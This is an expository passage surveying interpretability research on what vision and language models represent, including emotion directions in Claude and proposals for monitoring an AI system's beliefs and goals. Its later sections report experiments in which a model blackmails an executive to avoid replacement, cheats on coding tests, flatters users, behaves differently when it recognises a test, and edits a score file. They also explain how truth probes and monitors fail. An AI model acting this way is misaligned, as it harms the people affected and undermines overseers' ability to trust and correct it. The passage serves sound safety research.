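On these numbers, the older ResNet-50 depended most on local shape. Cat parts such as pointed ears are therefore a fourth candidate for the content of its cat state. The evidence is limited because smoothing leaves some texture behind, and the sharp edges of shuffled tiles may lower a network's accuracy for other reasons. Still, a network that keeps 80% of its accuracy without most of the texture can't be recognising animals by their fur alone.

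Two other studies support parts of this criticism. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the conflicting texture from the background raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures did. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagreed about which texture a picture contained. Their agreement was 0.29 for textures and 0.73 for shapes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

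Kim and colleagues built a new test with clearer pictures. On it, ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, which is almost no preference. But the test shows shapes and textures separately and takes them from different categories, such as clocks for shape and strawberries for texture. It therefore measures how well a network recognises each cue, not which cue decides the answer when the two conflict, as in a picture of a cat with another animal's skin.

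### Newer vision models

Networks trained only to label pictures still tend to follow texture rather than shape on the original kind of test. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) reports that these networks typically have a shape bias of 0.2–0.4, compared with about 0.96 for adults. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found the same tendency in standard networks on a set of small pictures, but networks trained with help from language shifted markedly towards shape.

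Models that answer questions about pictures fall in between. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports that a range of these models followed shape in 52.9–73.8% of their decisions when choosing from a list of categories. Rewording the prompt moved one model's score between 49% and 72% without much effect on its accuracy. The model's activity for a repainted cat must therefore carry information about both the cat's shape and the elephant's skin, and the question helps determine which one the answer uses.

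Lu and colleagues brought networks' shape bias much closer to people's by training them first on blurred, faint and nearly colourless pictures, roughly what a newborn sees, and then on gradually sharper ones. One version reached a shape bias of 0.90 on a large set of pictures. Another version, which balanced shape bias against accuracy, reached 0.83 and lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy.

Another test, which avoided the disputed repainted pictures, measured whether models could recognise an abstract shape formed by the layout of a scene. GPT-4o found the shape in 15.2% of cases and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.2%, against 36.2% for the best network with infant-like training. Newer models have since replaced both, so these numbers may understate what current systems can do. The results still show that a model can talk fluently about cats and be poor at recognising a shape without its usual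 surface.

### Animals, mammals and dogs in a language model

A model trained only on text sees no images of animals, but it could still represent how animal categories are nested. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) looked for this nesting in the Gemma and Llama-3 models. They took more than 900 categories from WordNet, a database that sorts nouns into a hierarchy, and studied the vectors that a model uses to score each possible next word.

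For each category, they estimated a vector along which all of its members extend about equally far and other words hardly extend at all. Their theory predicts how the vectors of nested categories should relate. Making the next word more likely to be a mammal than a bird shouldn't affect whether it is an animal or a plant. The step from "animal" to "mammal" should therefore be at right angles to the "animal" vector:

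$$v_{\text{animal}} \cdot (v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

For example, in a space with three dimensions, the vectors might be:

| Category | Vector |
|---|---|
| animal | (2, 0, 0) |
| mammal | (2, 1, 0) |
| dog | (2, 1, 1) |
| cat | (2, 1, −1) |

Each narrower category's vector is the broader category's vector plus a component at right angles to it. The step from "cat" to "dog" is (0, 0, 2), which changes only the kind of mammal. Park and colleagues rescaled the space, as their theory requires, and found that the vectors in both models roughly followed this pattern.

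A 2024 reply on the forum LessWrong, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, objected that the same right angles appear where there is no meaningful hierarchy. A short calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose $n$ animal words have completely unrelated vectors, each of length 1 and at right angles to the rest. Let $a$ be the average of all $n$ vectors, and $b$ the average of the $m$ that belong to mammals. Then

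$$a \cdot b = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad a \cdot a = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad a \cdot (b - a) = 0$$

The right angle appears simply because one group contains the other. Any group of words and any part of it would give the same result.

This seriously weakens the right angles as evidence, but it doesn't explain another of Park and colleagues' findings. Animal words that they had left out when estimating the "animal" vector also extended along it, while random words didn't. If the vectors were unrelated, the new animal words would have behaved like the random ones. So the models seem to have a shared direction for animals, though the evidence for a special geometry of hierarchy is weaker.

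Adding the "animal" vector to a model's final activity pattern raises the scores of animal words together, because the model scores each word by multiplying that pattern by the word's vector. This does not show whether earlier layers use the same hierarchy, for instance to infer that a dog breathes because animals do.

### When an animal feature misses dogs

Nested categories cause problems for sparse autoencoders. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described feature splitting, in which a single feature in a small autoencoder becomes several narrower features in a larger one. A feature for dogs might split into features for poodles, terriers and other breeds. This does little harm if every mention of a dog still activates one of them.

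A worse problem is feature absorption, which *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) identified using the first letters of words, where the right answer is clear. Some features seemed to respond to words starting with a certain letter but were inactive for some of those words. For example, one feature for words starting with S missed "short". A feature for that specific word was active instead and had taken over the information about the first letter. Linear probes could still read the first letter from the model's own activity.

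The same could happen with animals, because every dog is an animal. Suppose the model's pattern for a dog is the sum of an "animal" direction and a "dog" direction, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. An autoencoder can rebuild this pattern in two ways:

- **Two features:** "animal" and "dog" are each active at strength 1, for a total activity of 2.
- **One feature:** a single "dog" feature points along the diagonal between the two directions and is active at strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

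Both rebuild the pattern exactly, but the second has lower total activity, so the sparsity penalty favours it. The autoencoder therefore learns a feature that is active for cats, horses and frogs but not for dogs, even though the model's pattern for a dog still contains the full "animal" direction. Someone who labels the feature "animal" might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat dogs as animals.

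An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence of misrepresentation. Before concluding that the model misrepresents dogs, researchers should check whether a probe trained on the original activity also misses them. They can also use a design that makes absorption less likely, such as the one Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. It trains nested lists of features at once, and the shorter lists must rebuild the activity without the extra features in the longer ones. A short list has no room for a "dog" feature, so its "animal" feature has to cover dogs too. The team reported that this design reduced absorption but did not eliminate it.

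### Spiders in words and pictures

A unit that responds to both photographs of cats and the written word "cat" is better evidence of a representation of cats than the cat neuron was, because neither fur nor spelling can explain both responses.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes many units of this kind in CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions. One responded to photographs of spiders, pictures of the word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, both drawn and in costume. The unit is in the part of CLIP that processes only images, so that part received the word as a picture of letters.

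Similar cells exist in people. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, in patients with epilepsy. The patients had electrodes there so that surgeons could locate the source of their seizures. The researchers showed each patient roughly a hundred pictures, then several different pictures of whatever had produced a response. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to different views of the same person, landmark, animal or object. Five of the 51 responded selectively to animals (spiders, seals and horses).

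The best-known of these "concept cells" responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name. It also responded to her dressed as Catwoman, but not to other people in the costume, so neither her face nor the costume explains its activity.

Other cells respond to animals in general. *A category-specific response to animals in the right human amygdala* (Mormann, Dubois and colleagues, 2011) analysed 489 neurons from 41 patients. Neurons in the right amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain best known for its role in emotion, responded more to pictures of animals than to pictures of people, landmarks or objects. The preference didn't seem to depend on whether the animals were pleasant or frightening, which counts against the idea that the cells were simply tracking fear. But the experiment used only pictures, so the cells could have been responding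 to a visual feature that most animals share.

A unit that responds to an animal in more than one format could still stand for several things. CLIP's unit might stand for spiders, or for a topic that includes Spider-Man. Quian Quiroga and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in a cell that responded to two actresses from the same television series. The unit could also stand for "a picture of a spider or the word 'spider'" rather than for spiders, which is an example of the disjunction problem. More tests with pictures and written words won't rule out this seemingly contrived interpretation. It becomes less plausible if the unit also responds to new formats, such as a drawing or a spoken name, and if later layers treat all of them alike.

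Testing a cell with a limited number of pictures can also make it look more selective than it is. A cell that responds to 1 in 200 of the things a person knows would usually respond to one or none of a hundred pictures, but it would respond to about 50 of 10,000 familiar things.

Recordings don't show what effect a response has, but in artificial networks researchers can test this by altering units. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) connected an image network trained without text to a language model trained without pictures. Some units in the language model converted input from the pictures into related words, and altering those units changed the model's captions.

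Goh and colleagues showed that such a link between formats can also cause errors. One of CLIP's units responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". When the researchers added dollar signs to a photograph of a dog, the model classified the dog as a piggy bank. Where the error occurred depends on what the unit represents. If it represents piggy banks, the unit itself misrepresented the photograph. But if it represents money, it correctly detected the dollar signs, and the error occurred when later processing turned "money" into "piggy bank". The cat with elephant skin raises the same question of interpretation, even though the CLIP unit responds to words as well as pictures.

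## How systems represent emotions

Showing that a network represents an emotion doesn't show that the network has it. The distinction is less obvious for emotions than for objects such as cats, because a system that represents sadness might conceivably also be sad. Still, representing an emotion and having it can occur separately. A cheerful novelist can write about a grieving widow, and a furious toddler may have no concept of anger.

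Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, traces the search for emotion representations back to 2017, when Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network only to predict the next byte of text. They found one unit that tracked sentiment (how positive or negative a text is) and influenced the network's output. In 2023, Tigges and colleagues found that transformers encode sentiment as a direction in the residual stream. The models often used this direction to summarise sentiment at neutral tokens, such as punctuation marks and names.

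### From stories to directions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, went from one scale of sentiment to 171 separate emotions. They work at Anthropic and studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found a direction for each emotion in four steps:

1. They had the model write one-paragraph stories about characters who feel a given emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words. The instructions banned the word itself and its direct synonyms.
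2. They ran the model on every story and averaged its residual stream over the tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. For each emotion $e$, they averaged the results over its 1,200 stories to get $\bar h_e$, then subtracted the average over all emotions:

$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171} \bar h_k$$

4. They ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$ along which its activity varied most, taking enough of them to cover half the variation. They then removed these from each emotion's direction:

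$$v_e' = v_e - \sum_i (v_e \cdot u_i)\,u_i$$

The subtraction in step 3 removes whatever all the stories share. It also removes much of the effect of topic, because the stories for each emotion covered the same 100 topics. Step 4 removes variation unrelated to emotion.

A direction extracted from stories about fear might detect only the typical vocabulary of fear. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore wrote 12 messages that suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog has died that morning, and in another, the user has been out of work for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice. Just before the model's reply, the direction for the intended emotion generally stood out. The "loving" direction was active for all 12 messages, perhaps because the model was about to answer kindly.

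In another test, the researchers varied only the dose in the user message "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain". As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction less so. In a similar message, early layers showed no systematic difference between 1,000 and 8,000 mg at the digit itself, but late layers showed more "terrified" activity for the larger dose. The directions do well on the information test because the model has to combine the number with what it has learned about the drug, which a detector of frightening words couldn't do.

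### Choosing between activities

To find out whether the model uses these directions, the researchers first measured its stated preferences among 64 activities. They had the model choose between every pair in both orders, which made 4,032 questions, and calculated Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, from the answers. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

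They then asked the model how it would feel about each of the 64 activities and recorded its activations on the words that described the activity. Activation along the "blissful" direction correlated with the activities' Elo scores at 0.71, and activation along the "hostile" direction correlated at −0.74.

For the steering test, they added an emotion direction on the words for half of the activities and left the other half alone. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, 212 extra points turn an even choice into one that the activity wins 77% of the time:

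$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-212/400}} \approx 0.77$$

Losing 303 points cuts the same even chance to about 15%. Across the 35 directions the researchers tried, each direction's effect on the scores closely matched its earlier correlation with them (r = 0.85).

The directions evidently affect the model's choices, but this doesn't show that they put the model in a mood. The researchers added the "hostile" direction to the model's activity at the words naming an activity, such as formatting a table, so the model may have represented the activity itself as hostile and avoided it for that reason. The steering was also strong, at half the average size of the residual stream.

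### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

The experiments on misbehaviour used much weaker steering, at most a tenth of the residual stream's average size. In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. The researchers used an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so readily that it did not blackmail anyone.

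A second experiment used seven programming tasks whose tests no legitimate solution can pass. In one task, a program must add up lists of numbers, including a list of 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second, about five times faster than the standard function. The numbers in the test lists are evenly spaced, so a program can cheat by checking a few entries and applying a formula that gives wrong answers for other lists. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

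The table shows how often the model misbehaved when the researchers added or subtracted a direction at a strength of 0.05.

| Steering | Blackmail in one scenario | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% | 100% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% | 100% |

Across all seven programming tasks, increasing the steering strength for "desperate" from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the cheating rate from about 5% to about 70%. The same change for "calm" lowered it from about 65% to about 10%.

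Subtracting "calm" also affected the model's tone. Its reasoning filled with capital letters and interruptions, and at one point included a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. When the researchers added "desperate" instead, the model cheated on the list task in calm, methodical prose that showed no sign of the emotion.

Only some negative emotions encouraged blackmail. Adding the "happy" or "sad" vector made it rarer. Adding "angry" made it more common up to a strength of about 0.025, but at 0.1 the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage over Kyle. Subtracting "nervous" also led to more blackmail, and the model expressed few of its usual moral reservations.

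A third experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it would be more honest to disagree. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, while subtracting them made it less sycophantic but harsher. When one user claimed to paint events before they happened, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a way to test the claim. With "loving" added, it called the supposed ability a gift and encouraged the user to paint with intention. With "calm" subtracted, it swore at the user and demanded that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

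These results are good evidence that the directions affect behaviour in a specific way. Adding "desperate" made blackmail more common and subtracting it eliminated blackmail, whereas the two should have had similar effects if steering merely damaged the model. Without steering, "desperate" also tended to be more active for the versions of the blackmail prompt that produced more blackmail, in a comparison of six versions with 50 runs each.

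However, subtracting a fixed amount can push the activity along the direction past zero, towards the opposite emotion. Deleting only that activity would better test what the model normally uses. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes a case in which Gilg and colleagues found a direction in the open model Gemma-3-27B. Steering along it controlled the model's choices between tasks, but deleting it left the model's normal choices almost unchanged.

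### Emotions in open models

Hollowell repeated the study's work on representation with Gemma 2 27B, an open model not trained as an assistant, following the published method as closely as possible and using 205,200 new stories from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In Claude, the emotion directions varied most along an axis that correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. The second axis correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, or how intense an emotion is. In Gemma, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.67, but the arousal axis appeared only in later layers and with the full set of 171 emotions, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated.

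The valence axis may not require much processing. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 using only the fixed lists of numbers Gemma looks up for each token. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected something like this and treated the arrangement of the emotions as a sanity check rather than a discovery.

In the test with 12 messages, the intended emotion never had the highest score in Gemma. After Hollowell corrected for some directions scoring higher than others whatever the message, the intended emotion was among the top 15 for all 12 messages. Hollowell added this correction only after the first test had failed, and therefore treats the result as suggestive. The scores also came from the end of the user's message, which had given weaker results in Claude too.

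Hollowell didn't test steering, but others have steered open models. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), Sun and colleagues report that steering one Llama model and two Qwen models along arousal changed how often the models refused requests and how sycophantic they were. Sun and colleagues suggest that the words models use to refuse are negative and low in arousal, so steering may just make those words more or less likely. This would explain Claude's cheating less well, since adding "desperate" changed which program the model wrote without adding any emotional language.

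### Whose emotion is it?

Harding's remaining criterion, that a representation could be wrong, is harder to apply because it depends on what a direction stands for. In the message about 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, the user reports feeling great, but the "terrified" direction is more active with the larger dose while the model is still processing the user's words. This is a mistake if the direction stands for the user's feelings, but correct if it stands for how frightening the situation is.

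Sofroniew and colleagues studied eight messages that call for a different emotion in the reply than in the message itself. One came from a user who had put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. The emotions represented at the end of the user's message and just before the reply were almost unrelated (r = 0.11). Those just before the reply predicted its emotional tone better (r = 0.87) than those at the end of the message did (r = 0.59).

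The directions seem to follow whichever emotion matters for the text at that point. This tends to be the user's emotion in the user's words and the emotion of the Assistant, the character the model plays, in the reply. When the researchers extracted new directions from dialogues, they found one set for the speaker's emotions and a nearly perpendicular set for the other person's. The model used the same two sets whether the human or the Assistant was speaking, and the results were similar when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2".

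Researchers also looked for a pattern that tracks one character's emotion throughout a conversation. They trained a probe on dialogues in which characters expressed their emotion, hid it, or talked about something else. The probe identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39–83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% by chance. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so the probe had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

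This doesn't rule out a lasting state that the probe couldn't read. The model can also retrieve an emotion from earlier text. After a sentence that gives two people different emotions, a later reference to one of them, such as "her", reactivates the representation of that person's emotion in the later layers. Attention can bring this information forward from the earlier tokens, so the representation doesn't have to stay active in between.

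Each direction is most naturally interpreted as standing for an emotion without specifying who has it, like the word "sad". In Chalmers's terms, it represents a concept and not a proposition. To represent that the user is sad, the model must also connect sadness to the user, much as it must connect Greg to Italy. The model is therefore not necessarily desperate whenever the "desperate" direction is active, since it may only be reading about a desperate character. The direction is harder to interpret when it is active during the Assistant's own reply and changes what the Assistant does.

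### Traits without concepts

A system can have a trait without representing it, and Chalmers thinks the "sycophancy" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet may mark such a trait. The model might instead have the explicit goal of being sycophantic, which would require the concept of sycophancy, but the published results don't settle which is right.

An experimenter could test whether a feature represents sycophancy by having the model read a story about a courtier who flatters a king, with no user to flatter. The courtier should activate the feature if it represents sycophancy, but not if it only marks the model's own habit of flattering users, even if amplifying the feature makes the model flatter them more.

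The emotion directions pass this kind of test because the researchers extracted them from stories about other people. Adding the "loving" direction makes the model more sycophantic, but the words it promotes, such as "treasure" and "loved", suggest that it represents affection. Control over a behaviour therefore isn't enough to show that a state represents that behaviour.

### What "functional emotions" means

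Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has "functional emotions", meaning that its representations of emotion concepts lead it to express itself and behave in ways modelled on people under the influence of an emotion. They stress that this doesn't imply that the model feels anything, and leave open whether any AI system could have experiences.

The researchers also point out differences from human emotions. The model has no heartbeat or hormones, and it uses the same directions to represent the emotions of the Assistant, users and fictional characters. They found no emotional state that persists through a conversation, although they doubt that persistence is a fair requirement for a system that can look back at earlier text.

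The researchers reject the idea that emotion representations are unimportant because the model is "just" playing a character. The model works for users by playing the Assistant, so whatever shapes that character also shapes what the model does. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a shorter account for general readers, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

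That comparison supports the claim about behaviour, but an actor can play a man in pain without being in pain. Williams argues that the evidence doesn't yet show functional valence, meaning states that play the role of pleasant or unpleasant feelings, whether or not they are conscious. He accepts that the directions distinguish positive from negative, come in degrees, and respond to suitable situations without anyone asking the model how it feels. But beliefs about the Assistant's emotions, or anyone else's, could also have these features.

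One thing missing is how feelings motivate behavior. Pleasure makes an animal seek more of something, and displeasure makes it seek less. People also act on the feeling itself, as when they take a painkiller for a headache. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't steer along the valence axis to test for this kind of motivation, and the blackmail results don't show a simple effect of valence.

Williams thinks an experiment by Ren and colleagues in 2026 came closer. They gave models a tool for ending conversations, and the models tended to use it more in the kinds of conversation they rated as making them less happy. The link was much stronger in some models than others. Models may also have learned that certain topics are inappropriate, which could lead them both to end conversations about those topics and to rate those conversations as sad.

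Feelings also belong to someone, a property Williams calls "mineness". Here the evidence counts somewhat against functional valence, because the same directions are active when the Assistant expresses sadness in its normal voice and when a user asks it to play a sad character. Williams doesn't consider this decisive, since people probably also use some of the same brain machinery for their own emotions and other people's. Some philosophers also argue that any mental states belong to the character and not to the underlying model, in which case it wouldn't matter that the emotions change when the character does.

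Williams suggests looking for the effects that moods have on thinking. People and animals in a bad mood tend to interpret ambiguous signs pessimistically, and nobody has tested whether the emotion directions have this effect. The experiment would be worth doing, but a positive result would be hard to interpret because the model learned from text in which sad people are often pessimistic. It could show the same bias just by imitating a sad character.

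## Why the distinction matters for AI safety

People deciding whether an AI system is safe to use want to know what the system takes to be true and what it is trying to bring about. An activity pattern that stands for nothing can't be true or false, and no outcome in the world would count as achieving it, so finding one doesn't tell them either of these things. It may still be worth finding, since removing it might make the system behave better.

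Even a pattern that stands for something may not be enough for safety research. Adding the "desperate" direction made Claude more likely to blackmail someone, but the direction doesn't specify who is desperate or what they want. Chalmers argues that safety research has to identify whole claims, not just concepts, and the system's attitudes towards those claims.

### From concepts to goals

Chalmers points out that when the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A monitor that raises an alarm whenever both concepts are active would raise the same alarm for a safety rule as for a plan to kill humans.

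Knowing the whole claim still leaves the attitude open. Imagine an AI system that manages a power grid and represents the claim that a hospital will lose power:

| If the claim is | We should expect the system to |
|---|---|
| a belief | warn the hospital or try to prevent the failure |
| a goal | cut the power |
| a supposition | work out the consequences, perhaps for an emergency plan |

The first row assumes that the system wants the hospital to keep running, because a belief predicts little until we know the system's goals. Chalmers thinks a system will tend to do what it believes will get it what it wants, and that this is plausibly part of what "want" and "believe" mean. If the grid system wants to cut the hospital's power and believes that switch 4 supplies it, we should expect it to turn off switch 4. If engineers rewire the grid and the system learns that switch 7 now supplies the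 hospital, we should expect it to turn off switch 7, even though it has never done so before.

Most of a system's attitudes, such as its beliefs and goals, are inactive at any given moment. For example, a person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. Chalmers suggests that a network encodes inactive attitudes in its weights and active ones in its activity patterns. A monitor that reads only activity patterns could therefore miss a goal that becomes active only in rare situations.

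### Thought logging

Chalmers's name for keeping a running log of a system's attitudes is thought logging. A second system would do the logging, using the network's structure, weights and activity, and perhaps facts about its surroundings. For the grid system, part of its output might be:

- **Goal:** the hospital keeps its power.
- **Judgement (0.95):** switch 4 supplies the hospital.
- **Supposition:** switch 4 fails.
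- **Judgement on that supposition (0.9):** the backup generator starts.

A complete log of a system's attitudes may be impossible, because a system that believes "switch 4 supplies the hospital" arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it, such as "switch 4 supplies the hospital or it is raining". Chalmers suggests logging only active attitudes, ranking attitudes by importance, or letting people search for particular kinds.

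He would also like the log to record reasons, by linking each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it. This would be especially useful for safety. A model might refuse to do something harmful because it judges the action wrong, or because it judges that someone is testing it. The refusals look the same, but only the first reason would still apply when nobody is testing the model.

No one has built such a logger, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades. He also warns that a sophisticated system could find ways to evade one.

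Researchers need some way to check a language model's written reasoning against its internal states. Many models already write out their reasoning in plain English before they answer, but Chalmers cites 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues suggesting that models often give false accounts of why they answered as they did. The written reasoning is also likely to leave out important attitudes.

### Probes for whole claims

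Probes can go beyond single concepts. Chalmers describes work from 2021 in which Belinda Li and colleagues gave a network short texts about a miniature world, such as "The key is in the chest". They trained probes to read from the network's activity whether claims like contains(chest, key) were true in that world.

A separate probe for every claim soon becomes impractical. With 50 people and 50 countries, there are 2,500 possible claims about who lives where. Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this by building each claim from its parts. They relied on the shared values that link "Greg" to "Italy" in a model's activity. As Chalmers describes it, the method works as follows:

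1. A name probe finds the names in the text, such as Greg and Anna.
2. A country probe finds the countries, such as Italy and France.
3. A binding probe checks which name and which country share the linking values.
4. The method combines each linked pair into a claim, such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

This method is a step from concepts to propositions, because it distinguishes "Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in France" from the same claim with the countries swapped. But researchers have to choose the kinds of claim in advance, so they can't use it to find a plan that nobody thought to look for. Training the probes also requires knowing which claims are true, which is easy in a miniature world but much harder in a real deployment.

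The method also doesn't show whether a model believes a proposition or has some other attitude toward it. Chalmers says that probes apply to belief-like states and that it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals. The link between Greg and Italy might be just as strong when the text says "Suppose Greg lived in Italy" or "Greg doesn't live in Italy" as when it says "Greg lives in Italy". An experimenter could test this by running the same probes on all three sentences.

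### Truth probes and lies

Lie detection is the most obvious safety use for probes. Burns and colleagues published *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* in 2022, and Azaria and Mitchell published *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* in 2023. Levinstein and Herrmann replied in 2024 with *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. The probes they tested failed on negated statements, apparently because the probes had found something that was only correlated with truth.

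Even a perfect truth probe wouldn't be a lie detector. Whether a model is lying depends on what it judges to be true, not on what is true:

| What the model asserts | True in fact? | Does the model judge it true? | Could it be a lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a correct answer | yes | yes | no |
| an honest mistake | no | yes | no |
| a successful lie | no | no | yes |
| a lie that happens to be true | yes | no | yes |

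Researchers usually train truth probes on simple statements that the model probably gets right. Those statements resemble the first and third rows, where truth and the model's judgement match, so good results can't show which one the probe tracks. The probe might also track what most people believe, which usually matches both. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need statements that the model reliably gets wrong, and statements that most people get wrong but the model gets right.

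Deception also involves an intent to mislead. An actor who says something false on stage has no such intent, and neither does a model that plays a villain at a user's request. A deception detector therefore has to distinguish at least two attitudes: judging a claim false and intending someone else to believe it.

A direction that works in one setting may not work in another. The truth direction that Yang and colleagues found in a Llama model nearly reversed in the later layers when the prompt told the model to lie. Suppose the direction turns 150 degrees from the one a monitor learned on honest prompts. A true statement that used to give a reading of 1 would now give cos 150°, or about −0.87. The monitor would confidently classify the statement as false when the model is told to lie, which is the situation the monitor is meant for.

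### The Jacobian lens

A probe tests for something its makers chose in advance. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) instead list the words that an activity pattern makes a model more likely to produce. They work at Anthropic, which published the study in July 2026, and they ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness, but the method doesn't depend on that theory.

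They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of derivatives. A derivative measures how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly. Here, the researchers measure how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ affects the final layer at that token or a later one, $t'$. They average the result over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

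$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

This gives one table of numbers per layer. To read an activity pattern $h_\ell$, they multiply it by the table and then apply the step that the model itself uses to turn its final pattern into word probabilities:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

$W_U$ holds the model's weights for scoring each token, and "norm" rescales the pattern. The result is a ranked list of tokens. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and works less well in earlier layers.

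Averaging matters because almost any pattern might lead to a given word in some context. Suppose one direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.5 per unit in every prompt, and another does so in only one prompt out of a thousand and has no effect in the rest. Their averages are 0.5 and 0.0005. The lens therefore gives more weight to patterns that tend to make the model say "spider" across prompts, whether or not it says the word in the current one.

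The model also uses these patterns in reasoning it doesn't write out. When it completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden middle step, such swaps made the target answer the model's top choice 70% of the time.

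### Unspoken recognition of a test

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues applied the lens to a version of the blackmail scenario from the emotion experiments. The list included "leverage" and "scandal" as the model read about the executive's affair, and "threat" and "survival" when it reached the announcement that he would shut it down. But the list had already included "fake" and "fictional" when the model was reading the early part of the prompt, before it had written anything.

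To find out whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each, with and without the ablation:

| | Model states that the scenario is a test | Model attempts blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 71% | 0 of 180 runs |
| Recognition ablated | 3% | 13 of 180 runs |

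The model's good behaviour in the original test evidently depended in part on these directions. The model still refused to blackmail in 167 of the ablated runs, mostly on ethical grounds, so other factors also mattered, and it is unlikely that the edit simply wrecked the model's reasoning. But the edit may have removed more than the recognition of a test, since a direction for "fake" could also help a model notice forged evidence or a false accusation.

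The lens produced similar words in other audits. An auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results. While the model was reading them, the lens's list contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud", and the model then left the results out of its answer without comment. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score, it edited the score file directly, and "manipulation" appeared in the list as it typed the false values.

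### Models trained to misbehave

In ordinary models, nobody knows for certain what the lens should find, so the researchers also tested models that other teams had deliberately trained to misbehave.

MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained one such model in stages, first on invented documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then on coding tasks with rewards, and finally with safety training that only partly removed the bad behaviour. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave each version 40 ordinary coding requests, such as writing a validator for credit-card numbers. They made each reply begin with "I" and counted how often words like "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared among the top ten.

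A comparison model without this training had essentially none of these words. All three versions of the misbehaving model had many, even on requests that offered no opportunity to cheat. On requests unrelated to coding, the lens showed no sign of a problem in any version.

Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), concludes that the model's malicious goal was evident even when the model wasn't acting on it. The word counts don't fully establish this, because the words were already common after the model had learned from the documents, before it learned to cheat by practice. At that point, they could have reflected an association between coding and cheating instead of a goal. The signal grew stronger with practice and weaker with safety training, which fits a developing goal better, but an association could have changed in the same way.

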